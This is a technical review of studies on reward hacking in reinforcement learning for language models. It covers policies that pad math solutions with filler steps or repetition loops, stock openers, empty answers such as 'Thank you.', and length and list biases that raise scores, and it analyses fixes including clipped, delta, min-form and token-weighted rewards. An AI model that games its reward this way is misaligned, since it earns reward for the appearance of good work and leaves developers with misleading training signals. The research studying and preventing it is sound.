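Each method has a gap. Clip does nothing about the two copies of "Solve for x", because they score above the threshold. Delta's gap doesn't show in the totals. PPO credits a step with the rewards from that step onwards, and Gao and colleagues prove that under Delta this amount is the step's own score plus the correctness reward. The last step receives only the correctness reward. So when the policy could either state the answer or write another "Step ready", the filler still receives 0.12 more credit. The matching deduction applies to the previous step, which the policy has already written.

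Combining the methods closes most of this gap. If Clip is applied first, "Step ready" is worth −0.58 and stating the answer is worth 0, so finishing is better. A copy that scores above the threshold is also worth 0, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages it.

### What happened to accuracy

The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set. The first column is for greedy decoding and the second for sampling at a temperature of 1.

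| Training reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| correctness only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| correctness + one score for the whole solution | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| correctness + raw step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| correctness + standardised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| correctness + standardised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
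| correctness + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| correctness + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| correctness + Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

After one pass through the training questions with raw step scores, the model solved fewer than half as many problems as it had before any reinforcement learning. Standardising the scores, as another group had done in its own training, only delayed the collapse. The run with standardised scores still looked healthy after two passes, so a developer who stopped checking then would have missed the collapse.

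Clip and Delta clearly prevented the collapse, but it is less clear that the model then learned anything from the step scores. The combined method beat the correctness reward alone by 0.86 points, or 43 of the 5,000 test problems, which could be due to chance. The evidence is better across the six Qwen models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, that Gao and colleagues trained. Adding the repaired step rewards raised sampled accuracy on MATH for all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Greedy accuracy rose for five and fell slightly for Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct.

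Training with Delta alone also stayed stable for all five epochs. Delta leaves a small incentive for filler, but it was evidently too weak at these weights to destabilize training over that period.

### Paying for progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reported a related exploit in *Rewarding Progress* the same month. They trained Google's Gemma models on mathematics problems and used a second model, called the prover, to evaluate steps. In one version, the policy received a bonus for each step equal to the prover's chance of solving the problem from there. Across several runs, the policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM".

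In the printed examples the phrase appears once per answer, so it is a stock phrase and not a repetition loop. As with the automatic labels above, the phrase received a bonus because the prover could still solve the problem after it. Correct answers would have received a higher reward, but the policy never stopped using the phrase.

Setlur and colleagues fixed this by rewarding each step for the change in the prover's chance of success. If Q_k is that chance after step k, the step earns Q_k − Q_{k−1}. When the prover has an 80% chance both before and after the policy restates the question, the restatement earns nothing. These rewards also telescope, summing to Q_K − Q₀. This method subtracts the previous step's value, whereas Delta subtracts the next step's, so an empty step earns nothing when the policy chooses whether to write it. This avoids Delta's gap. Policies trained this way were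 more than 7 percentage points more accurate than policies rewarded only for the outcome.

They also argue against treating repetition as a fault in itself. A policy may need simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer it couldn't otherwise find. Rewarding progress allows such steps, whereas a direct penalty for repeated text would discourage them.

### A repeat score, and a reward that never rises above zero

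Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, measured how much repetition each kind of step reward produced. Their method, conditional reward modelling, estimates for each step the probability h_k that the solution goes irrecoverably wrong there, given that it was still on track before. The step's reward is

log(1 − h_k).

A step with a 1% chance of ruining the solution receives a reward of −0.01, and one with an 80% chance receives −1.61. The rewards add up to the logarithm of the probability that no step ruins the solution, so an extra step cannot increase the total.

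*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) ranks finished solutions by multiplying the step probabilities together, which gives the probability that every step is correct. A filler step scored 0.20 adds 0.20 to Gao and colleagues' sum but cuts this product to a fifth of its value. A process reward model can therefore work well for choosing between solutions and still encourage filler when the same step scores are summed in training. Conditional reward modelling uses the logarithm of such a product in training.

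Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step rewards alone, without a correctness reward. They compared conditional reward modelling with an ordinary process reward model and with one trained to rank steps against each other. All three reward models were trained on the same automatically labelled solutions. They measured repetition as the larger of rep-2 and rep-3, after removing code and formulas from the text.

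With the ordinary model and the ranking model, the reward climbed quickly while responses grew longer and accuracy fell. The repeat scores approached their maximum of 1, whereas they stayed stable with conditional reward modelling. Rep-2 also rises with length in normal prose, so small differences in the score would mean little, but a score near 1 is far outside the range for normal prose.

Two printed samples show the loops. In one, a solution about an arithmetic sequence repeats "Let's solve the first 9 terms:" and then breaks down into "Let" and "Let9". In the other, the answer to a question about how many residents own four kinds of object ends in line after line about finding the values of a function f(x), which does not appear in the question. The policy had apparently learned to produce text that scored well whatever the question was.

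On a 500-problem subset of MATH, conditional reward modelling scored 77.8%, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary process reward model, 72.0% for the ranking model and 76.2% for a correctness reward alone. The 71.6% is surprisingly high for a policy that had collapsed into loops, so it may come from a checkpoint before the worst of the collapse. On AIME 2024, conditional reward modelling scored 43.3% and the correctness reward 30.0%, a difference of only four problems out of 30.

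### When the exploit is a short answer

If positive step rewards encourage long solutions, negative ones should encourage short ones, because each extra step can lower the total. Zhang, Shan and colleagues found signs of this when they took the logarithm of the scores from the ordinary and ranking models, which made all of those rewards negative or zero, and response length collapsed. But length also collapsed when they used 1 − h_k as the reward in their own method, even though those rewards are never negative and so should have encouraged longer responses. Summing the step rewards therefore explains why filler is rewarded, but it doesn't fully predict whether responses will get longer or shorter in a given run.

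Policies can learn other exploits when the reward doesn't add up the scores of individual steps. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME problems with two open process reward models and no correctness reward. From the first reward model, they used only the score at the final step. The policy wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning, and its reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while its accuracy never exceeded 4%. When the researchers had another model rephrase these solutions without changing the mathematics, the average score on new problems fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so about 43% of the gain had come from wording.

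With the second reward model, the reward was the lowest score given to any step, an approach related to min-form credit assignment. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." and stopped. That sentence contains no error, so its lowest score is high. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes other work in which policies either add many correct but unnecessary steps or use extremely few.

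Clip never rewards a good step, so it could have the same weakness without a reward for correct answers. Unlike Tiwari and colleagues' policies, the policy in Gao and colleagues' runs had a reason to keep solving the problem, because a correct answer was worth 5 points.

### Automatic labels and human judgement

Gao and colleagues' run was not strictly RLHF, because its reward used no human preferences. Like reward models in RLHF, its reward model is weak on text unlike its training data. It differs mainly in its labels, which record whether another model could still reach the answer.

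Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how much the source of the labels matters. They trained reward models on automatic labels of this kind, on labels from an LLM judge, and on human step labels from PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman and colleagues collected at OpenAI. They then used two tests. In ProcessBench, the reward model must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. In the other test, it picks the best of eight solutions.

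| Source of step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench (F1) | Accuracy, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| automatic, earlier public dataset | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| automatic, new dataset | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| human | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The reward model trained on human labels was the best at detecting wrong steps, even though it had the smallest dataset. The model trained on the new automatic labels was slightly better at picking solutions, so a developer who relied on that popular test would not have noticed that it was worse at detecting wrong steps. The researchers attribute this weakness to the automatic labels, which estimate the chance of future success, while a process reward model is supposed to judge the current step.

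Human step labels also differ from preferences. Lightman and colleagues asked people to mark each step positive, negative or neutral, where neutral included steps that were technically valid but poor suggestions. People would probably have marked "Understand pattern" neutral. Lightman and colleagues left open whether to count neutral steps as good or bad, so the developer decides whether such a step earns any reward. They used their reward model only to select solutions and did not train a policy against it, so their results can't show whether human labels would have prevented the filler.

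Human labels would probably have helped with empty steps but less with repeated ones. A person who judges only whether a step is correct will accept a correct step the second time too, and if the return is a plain sum, the policy is rewarded twice. That part of Gao and colleagues' result should apply to any reward that adds up positive scores for steps or tokens. Ellipses spread through Pang and colleagues' translations under such a reward, even though its scores came from human experts. The part that depends on lenient automatic labels applies less well to a reward model trained on human comparisons of whole responses.

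Human labels can also introduce bias. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, found that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. They argue that a reward model trained on such data learns to score plausible steps too highly. Qwen-PRM-7B, one of the models they tested, identified 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones. GenPRM-7B did not show this bias, identifying 52% of correct steps and 74% of incorrect ones.

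To fix this, they trained the reward model on pairs of a right and a wrong next step for the same unfinished solution. This reduced the share of wrong steps it accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%. They made many of the wrong steps by presenting a later step from the same solution too early, so the reward model has to detect whether a step belongs at that point. A repeated step is the reverse, an earlier step that appears again too late. Developers could generate examples of repeated steps from existing solutions in the same way, without new human labels.

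## A training run that collapsed into repetition within five updates

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) fitted a reward model to PRM800K's human step labels and, unlike Lightman and colleagues, trained policies against it. Both runs that added up the step scores collapsed at training step 25, despite the human labels. Runs with the paper's method, PURE, which uses the lowest step score instead, lasted much longer. One PURE run still fell into repetition, and its logs show that the collapse took no more than five updates.

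### The sum and the minimum

Cheng and colleagues' reward model gives good steps positive scores and bad steps negative ones. Sum-form credit assignment, the usual rule in reinforcement learning, credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Min-form credit assignment depends on the worst step. If r_k is the score of step k, n the number of steps and w the position of the lowest score, the credit for step t is

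min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

Every step up to the worst one therefore gets the worst score, and the steps after it get nothing. The table applies both rules to a response from training that has three planning steps and six working steps. Four of the working steps were wrong, and the reward model gave each of them a negative score.

| Step | Score | Sum-form credit | Min-form credit |
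|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 (working) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 (working) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 (working) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 (working) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 (working) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 (working) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

The sum-form update makes planning more likely and working less likely, including the good working in steps 4 and 6. Cheng and colleagues report that policies trained this way learned to plan without solving. One response to a trigonometry question has seven headed steps about which identities to use and never calculates anything. The collapse at step 25 more closely resembles the generic steps, such as "Understand pattern", that Gao and colleagues' policy wrote before it began to loop. Cheng and colleagues do not describe it as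 a repetition loop.

In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by reweighting the scores:

r*_k = r_k · exp(−r_k / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T).

A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value used in training, the reweighted scores in the example add up to −0.66, close to the true minimum of −0.70. The rest of the training code can keep adding scores.

Under the exact minimum, repeating a good step adds no reward, so min-form removes the incentive for filler, as Clip and Delta did. It penalises a repeated step only if the reward model scores the repeat below every other step.

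One of the two runs that collapsed at step 25 also had a correctness reward, which did not prevent the collapse. By step 80, both averaged around 30 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.5 for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The matching min-form runs stayed stable for more than 200 steps, but the policy eventually exploited the reward in every min-form run that used process rewards alone. In the run shown, this began at step 270, and the policy learned to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The reward model reads a solution from left to right, so its score for such a step does not account for the fact that nothing follows. Adding a correctness reward on about a tenth of the problems prevented this exploitation.

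### Steps 361 to 380

Cheng and colleagues used this mixture of rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, but doubled the process rewards. At each step, the policy generated eight responses to each of 64 problems and was then updated once. Responses could be up to 8,192 tokens long.

Up to step 360, wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than right ones, but training remained healthy. No right response was highly repetitive or reached the length limit. Right responses of both kinds first appeared at step 361. At step 365, rewards and accuracy dropped sharply. Length, repetition and the share of responses reaching the limit kept rising until step 380 in both right and wrong responses.

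Steps 361 to 365, inclusive, are five updates based on 2,560 responses. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the repetitive responses judged correct, which they call pseudo-positive samples, caused the collapse. The timing supports them, because incorrect repetitive responses had appeared earlier without doing visible harm. But this is one run, and the accepted loops may have been an early symptom of a policy that was already deteriorating. The mixed run at normal weight stayed stable, but its training curves come from a different base model, so the comparison doesn't establish that doubling the process rewards mattered.

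Cheng and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported benchmark scores for the best one. The checkpoint from step 350 predates the first accepted loop, so a published score can look normal even if the run later collapsed.

### A repetition score built from suffixes

Cheng and colleagues detected loops with a function from another open project, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The function compares a text's suffixes, each of which runs from some position to the end. If two suffixes begin with the same 300 characters, the text contains the same 300-character passage twice. The length of this shared opening is called the longest common prefix.

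A standard way to turn these lengths into a score is to sort the suffixes alphabetically and add up the lengths of the prefixes that neighbours share. The total equals the number of substrings that repeat an earlier one. Dividing it by the number of all substrings, n(n + 1)/2 for a text of n characters, gives a value between 0 and 1. For "abab", the sorted suffixes are "ab", "abab", "b" and "bab". Neighbours share prefixes of 2, 0 and 1 characters, so 3 of the 10 substrings are repeats and the score is 0.3.

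In a long text, the score is roughly the square of the share that continues an exact copy. A response that gives its whole solution twice, word for word, would score about 0.25. Cheng and colleagues count a response as highly repetitive if it scores above 0.2, so a short loop that filled 40% of a response would not be counted, and it would have to fill about 45% to reach the threshold.

The score gives long copied passages much more weight than rep-n does, so ordinary recurring phrases hardly affect it. Like rep-n, it misses text that repeats an idea in different words.

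Cheng and colleagues tried giving the pseudo-positive samples a correctness reward of 0 instead of 1, but this helped little. They report that the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the score did not detect, and that training still collapsed.

The change was also weaker than it sounds, because it replaced the correctness reward, which only a tenth of the problems had, and apparently left the process rewards as they were. A reward of 0 discourages a response only if other responses to the same problem scored higher. If the other seven were wrong too, the looping response got an advantage of zero from this part of the reward. The result therefore doesn't show that removing all reward from loops, or penalising them, would fail.

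### Why neither reward stopped the loops

The correctness reward came from a rule that compares the final answer with the known one and ignores any repetition in the rest of the response. The rule accepted the looping responses because their answers matched. Some of them ran into the length limit, so their answers must have appeared before the cut-off.

Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model did not penalize the loops because its training data, which labeled the correctness of each step, did not include such patterns. Under min-form credit, one low score among the copies would have been enough to penalize the loop. A score of −0.70 for one copy, for example, would have lowered the reward by about 1.4 points after doubling, more than the one point given for a right answer.

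This case is better described as a failure to penalise repetition than as a reward for it. The rewards fell when training collapsed, whereas in the StackLLaMA runs and in Gao and colleagues' filler run the policy had learned to score higher. The study doesn't show that either reward scored a looping response higher than the same response without its loop.

Rules can also reward repetition directly. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checks. One check rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, but OLMo3-7B learned to insert repetitive English words that made the detector misclassify its answers. Its correct answers therefore earned a reward only when they contained the repetition.

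A similar collapse can happen without a learned reward model. Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model using only a rule that checks answers to set the reward. Around step 240 of one run, the reward became unstable, and both the average repetition score and the share of responses cut off at the length limit rose sharply to 1.0. In one printed example, the model correctly works out the expected number of red-black neighbours in a circle of cards, 1352/51, and then writes "52 × 26 / 51" over and over.

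Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the same time scale in *ProofVerifier*. They trained models to judge whether a proof is valid and rewarded only the final verdict, which even a random guess gets right half the time. The models began to produce repeated phrases, interruptions and loops while still sometimes reaching the right verdict. In the cases the researchers inspected, severe degradation often followed within 5 to 10 updates. They added an LLM judge to flag odd text, and flagged responses earned no reward, whatever their verdict. Such a judge can in principle detect reworded repetition, which the suffix score can't. With the judge and a change to the loss, the models trained for more than 300 steps.

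### How a rare loop can take over in five updates

A simple model shows how amplification across updates can be this fast. It is an illustration and not a fit to any of these runs. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of a response by e^(ηA), where A is its advantage and η is the size of the update, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. If all loops have the same advantage and all other responses share a lower one, the rescaling cancels out of the odds, and each update multiplies the odds of a loop by

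e^(η · gap),

where the gap is the difference between the two advantages. The odds triple when η · gap is ln 3, or about 1.1.

If loops start at 0.5% of responses, their odds are 0.005 / 0.995, or 0.00503. If each update triples those odds, five updates multiply them by 3⁵ = 243, which gives 1.22. Loops then make up 1.22 / 2.22, or 55%, of responses.

| Updates | Share of loops | Loops among 512 responses |
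|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 8 |
| 2 | 4.3% | 22 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 61 |
| 4 | 28.9% | 148 |
| 5 | 55.0% | 281 |

Average length and average reward would barely change during the first two updates. The number of loops that earned reward would be a better warning. It rose from zero in the PURE run four steps before the collapse.

The model also suggests why removing the reward for one kind of loop may achieve little. Suppose loops of near-synonyms are ten times rarer than exact loops but still earn reward. If their odds triple with each update, they become as common as exact loops would have been only ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, updates later.

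However, a correctness reward alone would not triple the odds if the policy learned about each response separately. A right answer earns the same reward with or without a loop. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the exact solution for GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common alternative to PPO, when GRPO's limit on the size of an update is removed. In that solution, training multiplies the probabilities of all accepted responses to a prompt by the same factor. If half of the responses were right, eliminating every wrong one would therefore only double the share of responses that are right and contain a loop.

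To reach a majority, loops must become more common relative to other right answers. This may happen because an update that strengthens copying in one response can also strengthen it in others, and the self-reinforcement effect then extends each loop that begins. Loops also contain many tokens, which can give them more influence on the update. Another possibility is that the process rewards favoured loops slightly. Cheng and colleagues' measurements don't distinguish between these possible explanations.

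Egashira and colleagues' results help explain why loops in right answers may be more dangerous than loops in wrong ones. They made a check accept any response that contained a chosen three-token phrase, even if the answer was wrong. During training, rare phrases could spread if they tended to occur in right answers, but became rarer if they tended to occur in wrong ones. In the PURE run, all highly repetitive responses before step 361 had wrong answers. The comparison is loose, because Cheng and colleagues' rule never rewarded a wrong answer for being repetitive.

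They also found that a check's initial error rate poorly predicted the result. Training could collapse completely even when the check rarely accepted a wrong answer at the start. Using a perfect check every tenth step only slowed one such collapse, but using it every second step prevented the collapse.

### One success in a group of eight

How strongly an update favours a looping response depends on how the algorithm turns rewards into advantages. GRPO uses the average reward of a group of responses to one prompt as the baseline, and then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If a share p of the group earns 1 and the rest earn 0, Mroueh shows that

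advantage of a success = √((1 − p) / p)

advantage of a failure = −√(p / (1 − p)).

With one success in eight, the success rate p is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.331. The success gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331 = 2.65, and each failure gets −0.38. With four successes in eight, each success gets an advantage of only 1.

Rare successes would receive more weight even without dividing by the standard deviation, but the difference would be smaller. In a group of eight, a lone success would have an advantage of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for each success when half the group succeeds. That is a ratio of 1.75 instead of 2.65. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the extra weight from the division a difficulty bias and recommends dropping the division. The bias can reinforce loops when a problem is so hard that only one response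 in the group is accepted, and that response contains a loop. Every token in the response, including the repeated ones, then gets an advantage of 2.65.

In the PURE run, Cheng and colleagues also sampled groups of eight, but they compared each response with the average of the other seven and did not divide by the standard deviation, so the figure of 2.65 does not apply. For the correctness reward, a lone success gets an advantage of 1 and each failure gets −0.14. They also tried GRPO and two other ways of computing advantages, and all performed similarly up to about step 150.

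Hu and colleagues argue that GRPO is vulnerable because it gives every token in a response the same advantage. PPO can vary the advantage from token to token because it trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from the text so far. In their set-up, a token's advantage is R − V, where R is the reward for the whole response and V is the critic's prediction before that token. Their critic learned to predict low rewards for text that had begun to loop. In most iterations, repeated tokens also got a lower average advantage than GRPO would have given them. The PPO run stayed stable for more than 400 steps under conditions in which GRPO had collapsed.

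The formula implies that this protection depends on loops usually failing. If the critic predicts 0.8 just before a loop begins and the response then fails, the token that starts the loop gets −0.8, which strongly discourages it. But if the rule accepts the response, a token deep in the loop, where the critic predicts 0.1, gets +0.9. A token at the same position in an accepted, coherent response, where the prediction stayed at 0.8, would get only +0.2. A critic that predicts low reward for loops therefore increases the reinforcement of those that succeed, at least until its predictions for loops rise.

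### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO's original loss averages over the tokens in each response and then over the responses, so each token in a response with advantage A and length L has a weight proportional to A / L. If a wrong answer of 500 tokens and a wrong loop of 8,000 tokens have the same negative advantage, the update pushes down each token in the loop only one sixteenth as hard as each token in the shorter answer.

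Liu and colleagues identified this bias in March 2025. It favours long responses among wrong ones, because each token is penalised less, and short responses among right ones, because each token is reinforced more. They found the same division by length in the PPO code of all five open projects they examined. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and traces much of the growth in response length to training on wrong answers.

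A longer response gets a weaker push on each token, but not necessarily on the response as a whole. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the longer response has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor. The paper still concludes, by a different argument, that GRPO encourages longer responses when the advantage is negative.

In a loop, the dilution matters most at the few tokens where the policy could have done something else. The gradient on a token's own logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Deep in a loop, p may be 0.9975, which makes 1 − p only 0.0025, so a negative advantage hardly changes the token's probability. The token that began the loop was less certain and could change much more, but its weight is divided by the full 8,000 tokens.

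Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University connected the bias to repetition in *DAPO* (2025), also published in March. They observed that very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, and that averaging within each response failed to penalise these effectively. Response length and randomness then grew to unhealthy levels. The researchers instead divided by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token had the same weight. This change raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 41% to 42% in a run that already had several other improvements, but the researchers say it made training more stable.

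Liu and colleagues divide by a fixed constant instead, which also gives every token the same weight, and remove the division by the standard deviation. In their test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, these changes together substantially shortened wrong responses and stopped length from growing after the reward had levelled off. They did not measure repetition. The bias does not lead to loops by itself, since Hu and colleagues' run was stable even though its PPO code was among the five that divide by length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the bias's effect as modest in GRPO, where right and wrong responses roughly balance, and stronger in GSPO, a later variant that adjusts whole responses instead of single tokens.

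Equal weight per token is a drawback when a rule accepts a loop. The loop then has a positive advantage, and each repeated token gets the full reinforcement that dividing by length would have weakened. Yang and colleagues, who used GSPO, found that with averaging inside each response, their models learned to accept proofs after a short, superficial check. With equal weight per token, responses grew longer and often repetitive.

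They settled on a mixture, with 60% of the weight from averaging within each response and 40% from weighting every token equally. The table applies the three schemes to a group of two responses, where an ordinary answer of 500 tokens and a loop of 8,000 tokens have advantages of equal size.

| Scheme | Weight of a loop token relative to an ordinary token | Loop's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
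| averaging within each response | 0.06 | 50% |
| equal weight per token | 1 | 94% |
| Yang and colleagues' mixture | 0.13 | 68% |

A larger share helps to suppress a loop that is wrong, but helps to spread one that is accepted. The weighting is the same in both cases, so Yang and colleagues combined the mixture with their LLM judge. They chose the 60% share by experiment and used it for models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

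## Repeated sentences and list items in chat and story writing

Chat answers, unlike mathematical solutions, have no obvious steps to score. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models that score single tokens, short phrases called segments, sentences and whole answers. In one example, sampled during PPO training, an answer about what causes earthquakes ends by repeating a sentence about tectonic plates and accumulated stress. The token-level reward model gave high scores to tokens in the repeated sentence, even in its second repeat. The segment-level model gave the repeats low scores.

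### Cutting text where the next token is hard to predict

The method divides a text using entropy, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token. If the model gives token i the probability p_i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log p_i.

The entropy of a model's next-token prediction is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The start of a phrase is usually harder to predict than the rest of it. After "tectonic", for example, "plates" is almost certain, but many words could follow "plates".

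Yin and colleagues ran each answer through the model they built the reward model from, and started a new segment wherever the entropy exceeded 1.75. With natural logarithms, that is the entropy of an even choice between about six tokens. A cutoff of 0 makes every token its own segment, and a cutoff of 1,000 makes the whole answer one segment, so they could train all three kinds of reward model with the same code.

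The training data records only which of two whole answers people or other judges preferred. The reward model learns from it by averaging its segment scores for each answer and putting the two averages into the Bradley-Terry formula. The comparisons therefore constrain the averages but not how the model distributes credit among segments. A token-level model can fit them by giving "tectonic" a high score wherever it appears in an answer about earthquakes, even if the answer has already made the point.

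Yin and colleagues attribute the repetition to the small size of the unit being scored. A token may be only a fragment of a word, and the reward model processes text from left to right, so it has to score each token without the text that follows. In their examples, token-level scores varied within a single word. A segment contains enough text to judge whether it adds anything. But a token-level model also has access to everything before the current token, so it could in principle learn to recognise a repeat, although small units make this harder.

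Splitting text by entropy may help in another way, which the researchers did not test. Repetition makes text more predictable. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a model that gives one token a probability of at least 95% has an entropy of at most 0.72, too low to start a new segment. Once every token in a loop is that predictable, the rest of the loop forms one segment and gets one score, whereas a token-level reward model would add a score for every token.

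The policy maximises the sum of the segment scores, so a repeat with a low positive score would still increase the total, as filler steps did in mathematics. To avoid this, Yin and colleagues subtract from each score the typical score for segments at the same relative position in an answer, and divide the result by the standard deviation. If the typical score is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a repeat that scores 0.1 receives −2.5. Without this adjustment, the average answer grew from 2,257 to 2,446 characters and quality fell.

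The table compares how policies trained from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, perform on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. An LLM judge compares each answer with a reference answer, and the win rate is corrected for length.

| Unit scored in training | Win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| none (before PPO) | 18.89% | 1,473 |
| whole answer | 27.05% | 2,164 |
| sentence | 25.56% | 2,626 |
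| segment | 31.05% | 2,257 |
| token | 27.82% | 1,940 |

The reward model also has to be trained on the same unit of text it will score. When the researchers used the whole-answer reward model to score segments, the win rate fell to 14.39%, below that of the untrained policy, and the average answer shrank to 691 characters.

Yin and colleagues report no repetition rate for any policy. Their only evidence about repeats is the earthquake example, which shows rewards as shades of colour. The policy trained on token scores wrote shorter answers than the one trained on segment scores, as it did with two other starting models. If token scores had often led to long loops, one would expect its answers to be longer. So the example shows a reward model failing to mark down a repeated sentence, but there is no evidence that the policy trained on it repeated itself more.

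### When longer answers score higher

Most reward models in RLHF score only the whole answer, but they can still encourage repetition if they prefer long answers, because restating a sentence adds length. Restating is also safer than writing a new sentence, which may contain a mistake that lowers the score.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Long Way to Go* how much of the reward could come from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), Stack Exchange votes, and artificial preferences between chat replies (RLCD). They then grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and measured how much the reward had risen within each range.

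| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, people preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the reward model's scores correlated closely with length. The reward models learned little from most comparisons and made their most confident predictions on pairs where the longer answer won. Balancing the data by length helped on Stack Exchange, where the correlation between score and length fell to −0.09 and the policy wrote shorter answers that beat those from standard PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

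These results give a rough estimate of how much reward a restated sentence could add. On WebGPT, the average answer grew by 130 tokens and the reward rose by 0.82 points, about 0.80 of which was associated with the added length. That is about 0.006 points per token, or 0.12 for a sentence of 20 tokens. At the study's KL coefficient of 0.04, such a sentence increases the reward after the KL penalty if its tokens add less than about 3 nats of KL. A sentence that copies an earlier one could easily meet this condition. The estimate assumes that the reward model scores restated text as highly as new text, which Singhal and colleagues didn't test.

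The researchers also replaced the learned reward with a rule that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, a set of LLM judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for standard PPO. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. Without a KL penalty, the length-only policies wrote longer answers on both datasets, but their win rates fell to 53% and 51%. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the policy had to add length through more descriptive writing. It is plausible that the penalty discourages a policy from starting a loop, but less plausible that it discourages the policy from continuing one.

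However, they did not measure repetition. A long answer may make ten points or make the same point ten times. One could test whether the reward model distinguishes these by replacing the second half of an answer with a restatement of the first, keeping the length the same, and comparing the scores. If the restated version scored as well as the original, the reward model would be rewarding length even when it adds no information.

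Researchers can also reward length deliberately. For *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write texts of thousands of words. Another model estimated a suitable range of lengths for each prompt, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words. A text within the range earned a length reward of 1, and a shorter one earned its length divided by the lower limit. With that example range, a 1,500-word story earns 0.56, but the same story pasted in twice is 3,000 words long and earns the full 1.

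Wu and colleagues recognised that a policy could reach the target length with nearly identical paragraphs, so they added a format reward that penalised overlap between passages. They report that slightly altered repeats still appeared. The incentive to repeat is clear from the formula here, because the length reward doesn't depend on what the text says. A separate reward model scored writing quality, and training weighted the three rewards equally.

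### Lists as a sign of quality

A list can raise the score through its format as well as its length. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed only the list formatting from 200 answers. GPT-4 Turbo, used as an LLM judge, preferred the version with the list 75.75% of the time, and open preference models did so 50% to 93.5% of the time, depending on the model. In a large collection of votes by chatbot users, 38.8% of preferred answers contained a list, compared with 31.7% of rejected ones, so people seem to share some of this preference.

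The researchers then created the bias on purpose. They first trained a reward model on comparisons with no lists in any answer, and it chose the list version in 51% of the test pairs. When they added comparisons in which the list version always won, this rose to 71.5% with additions equal to just 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% with 0.7%.

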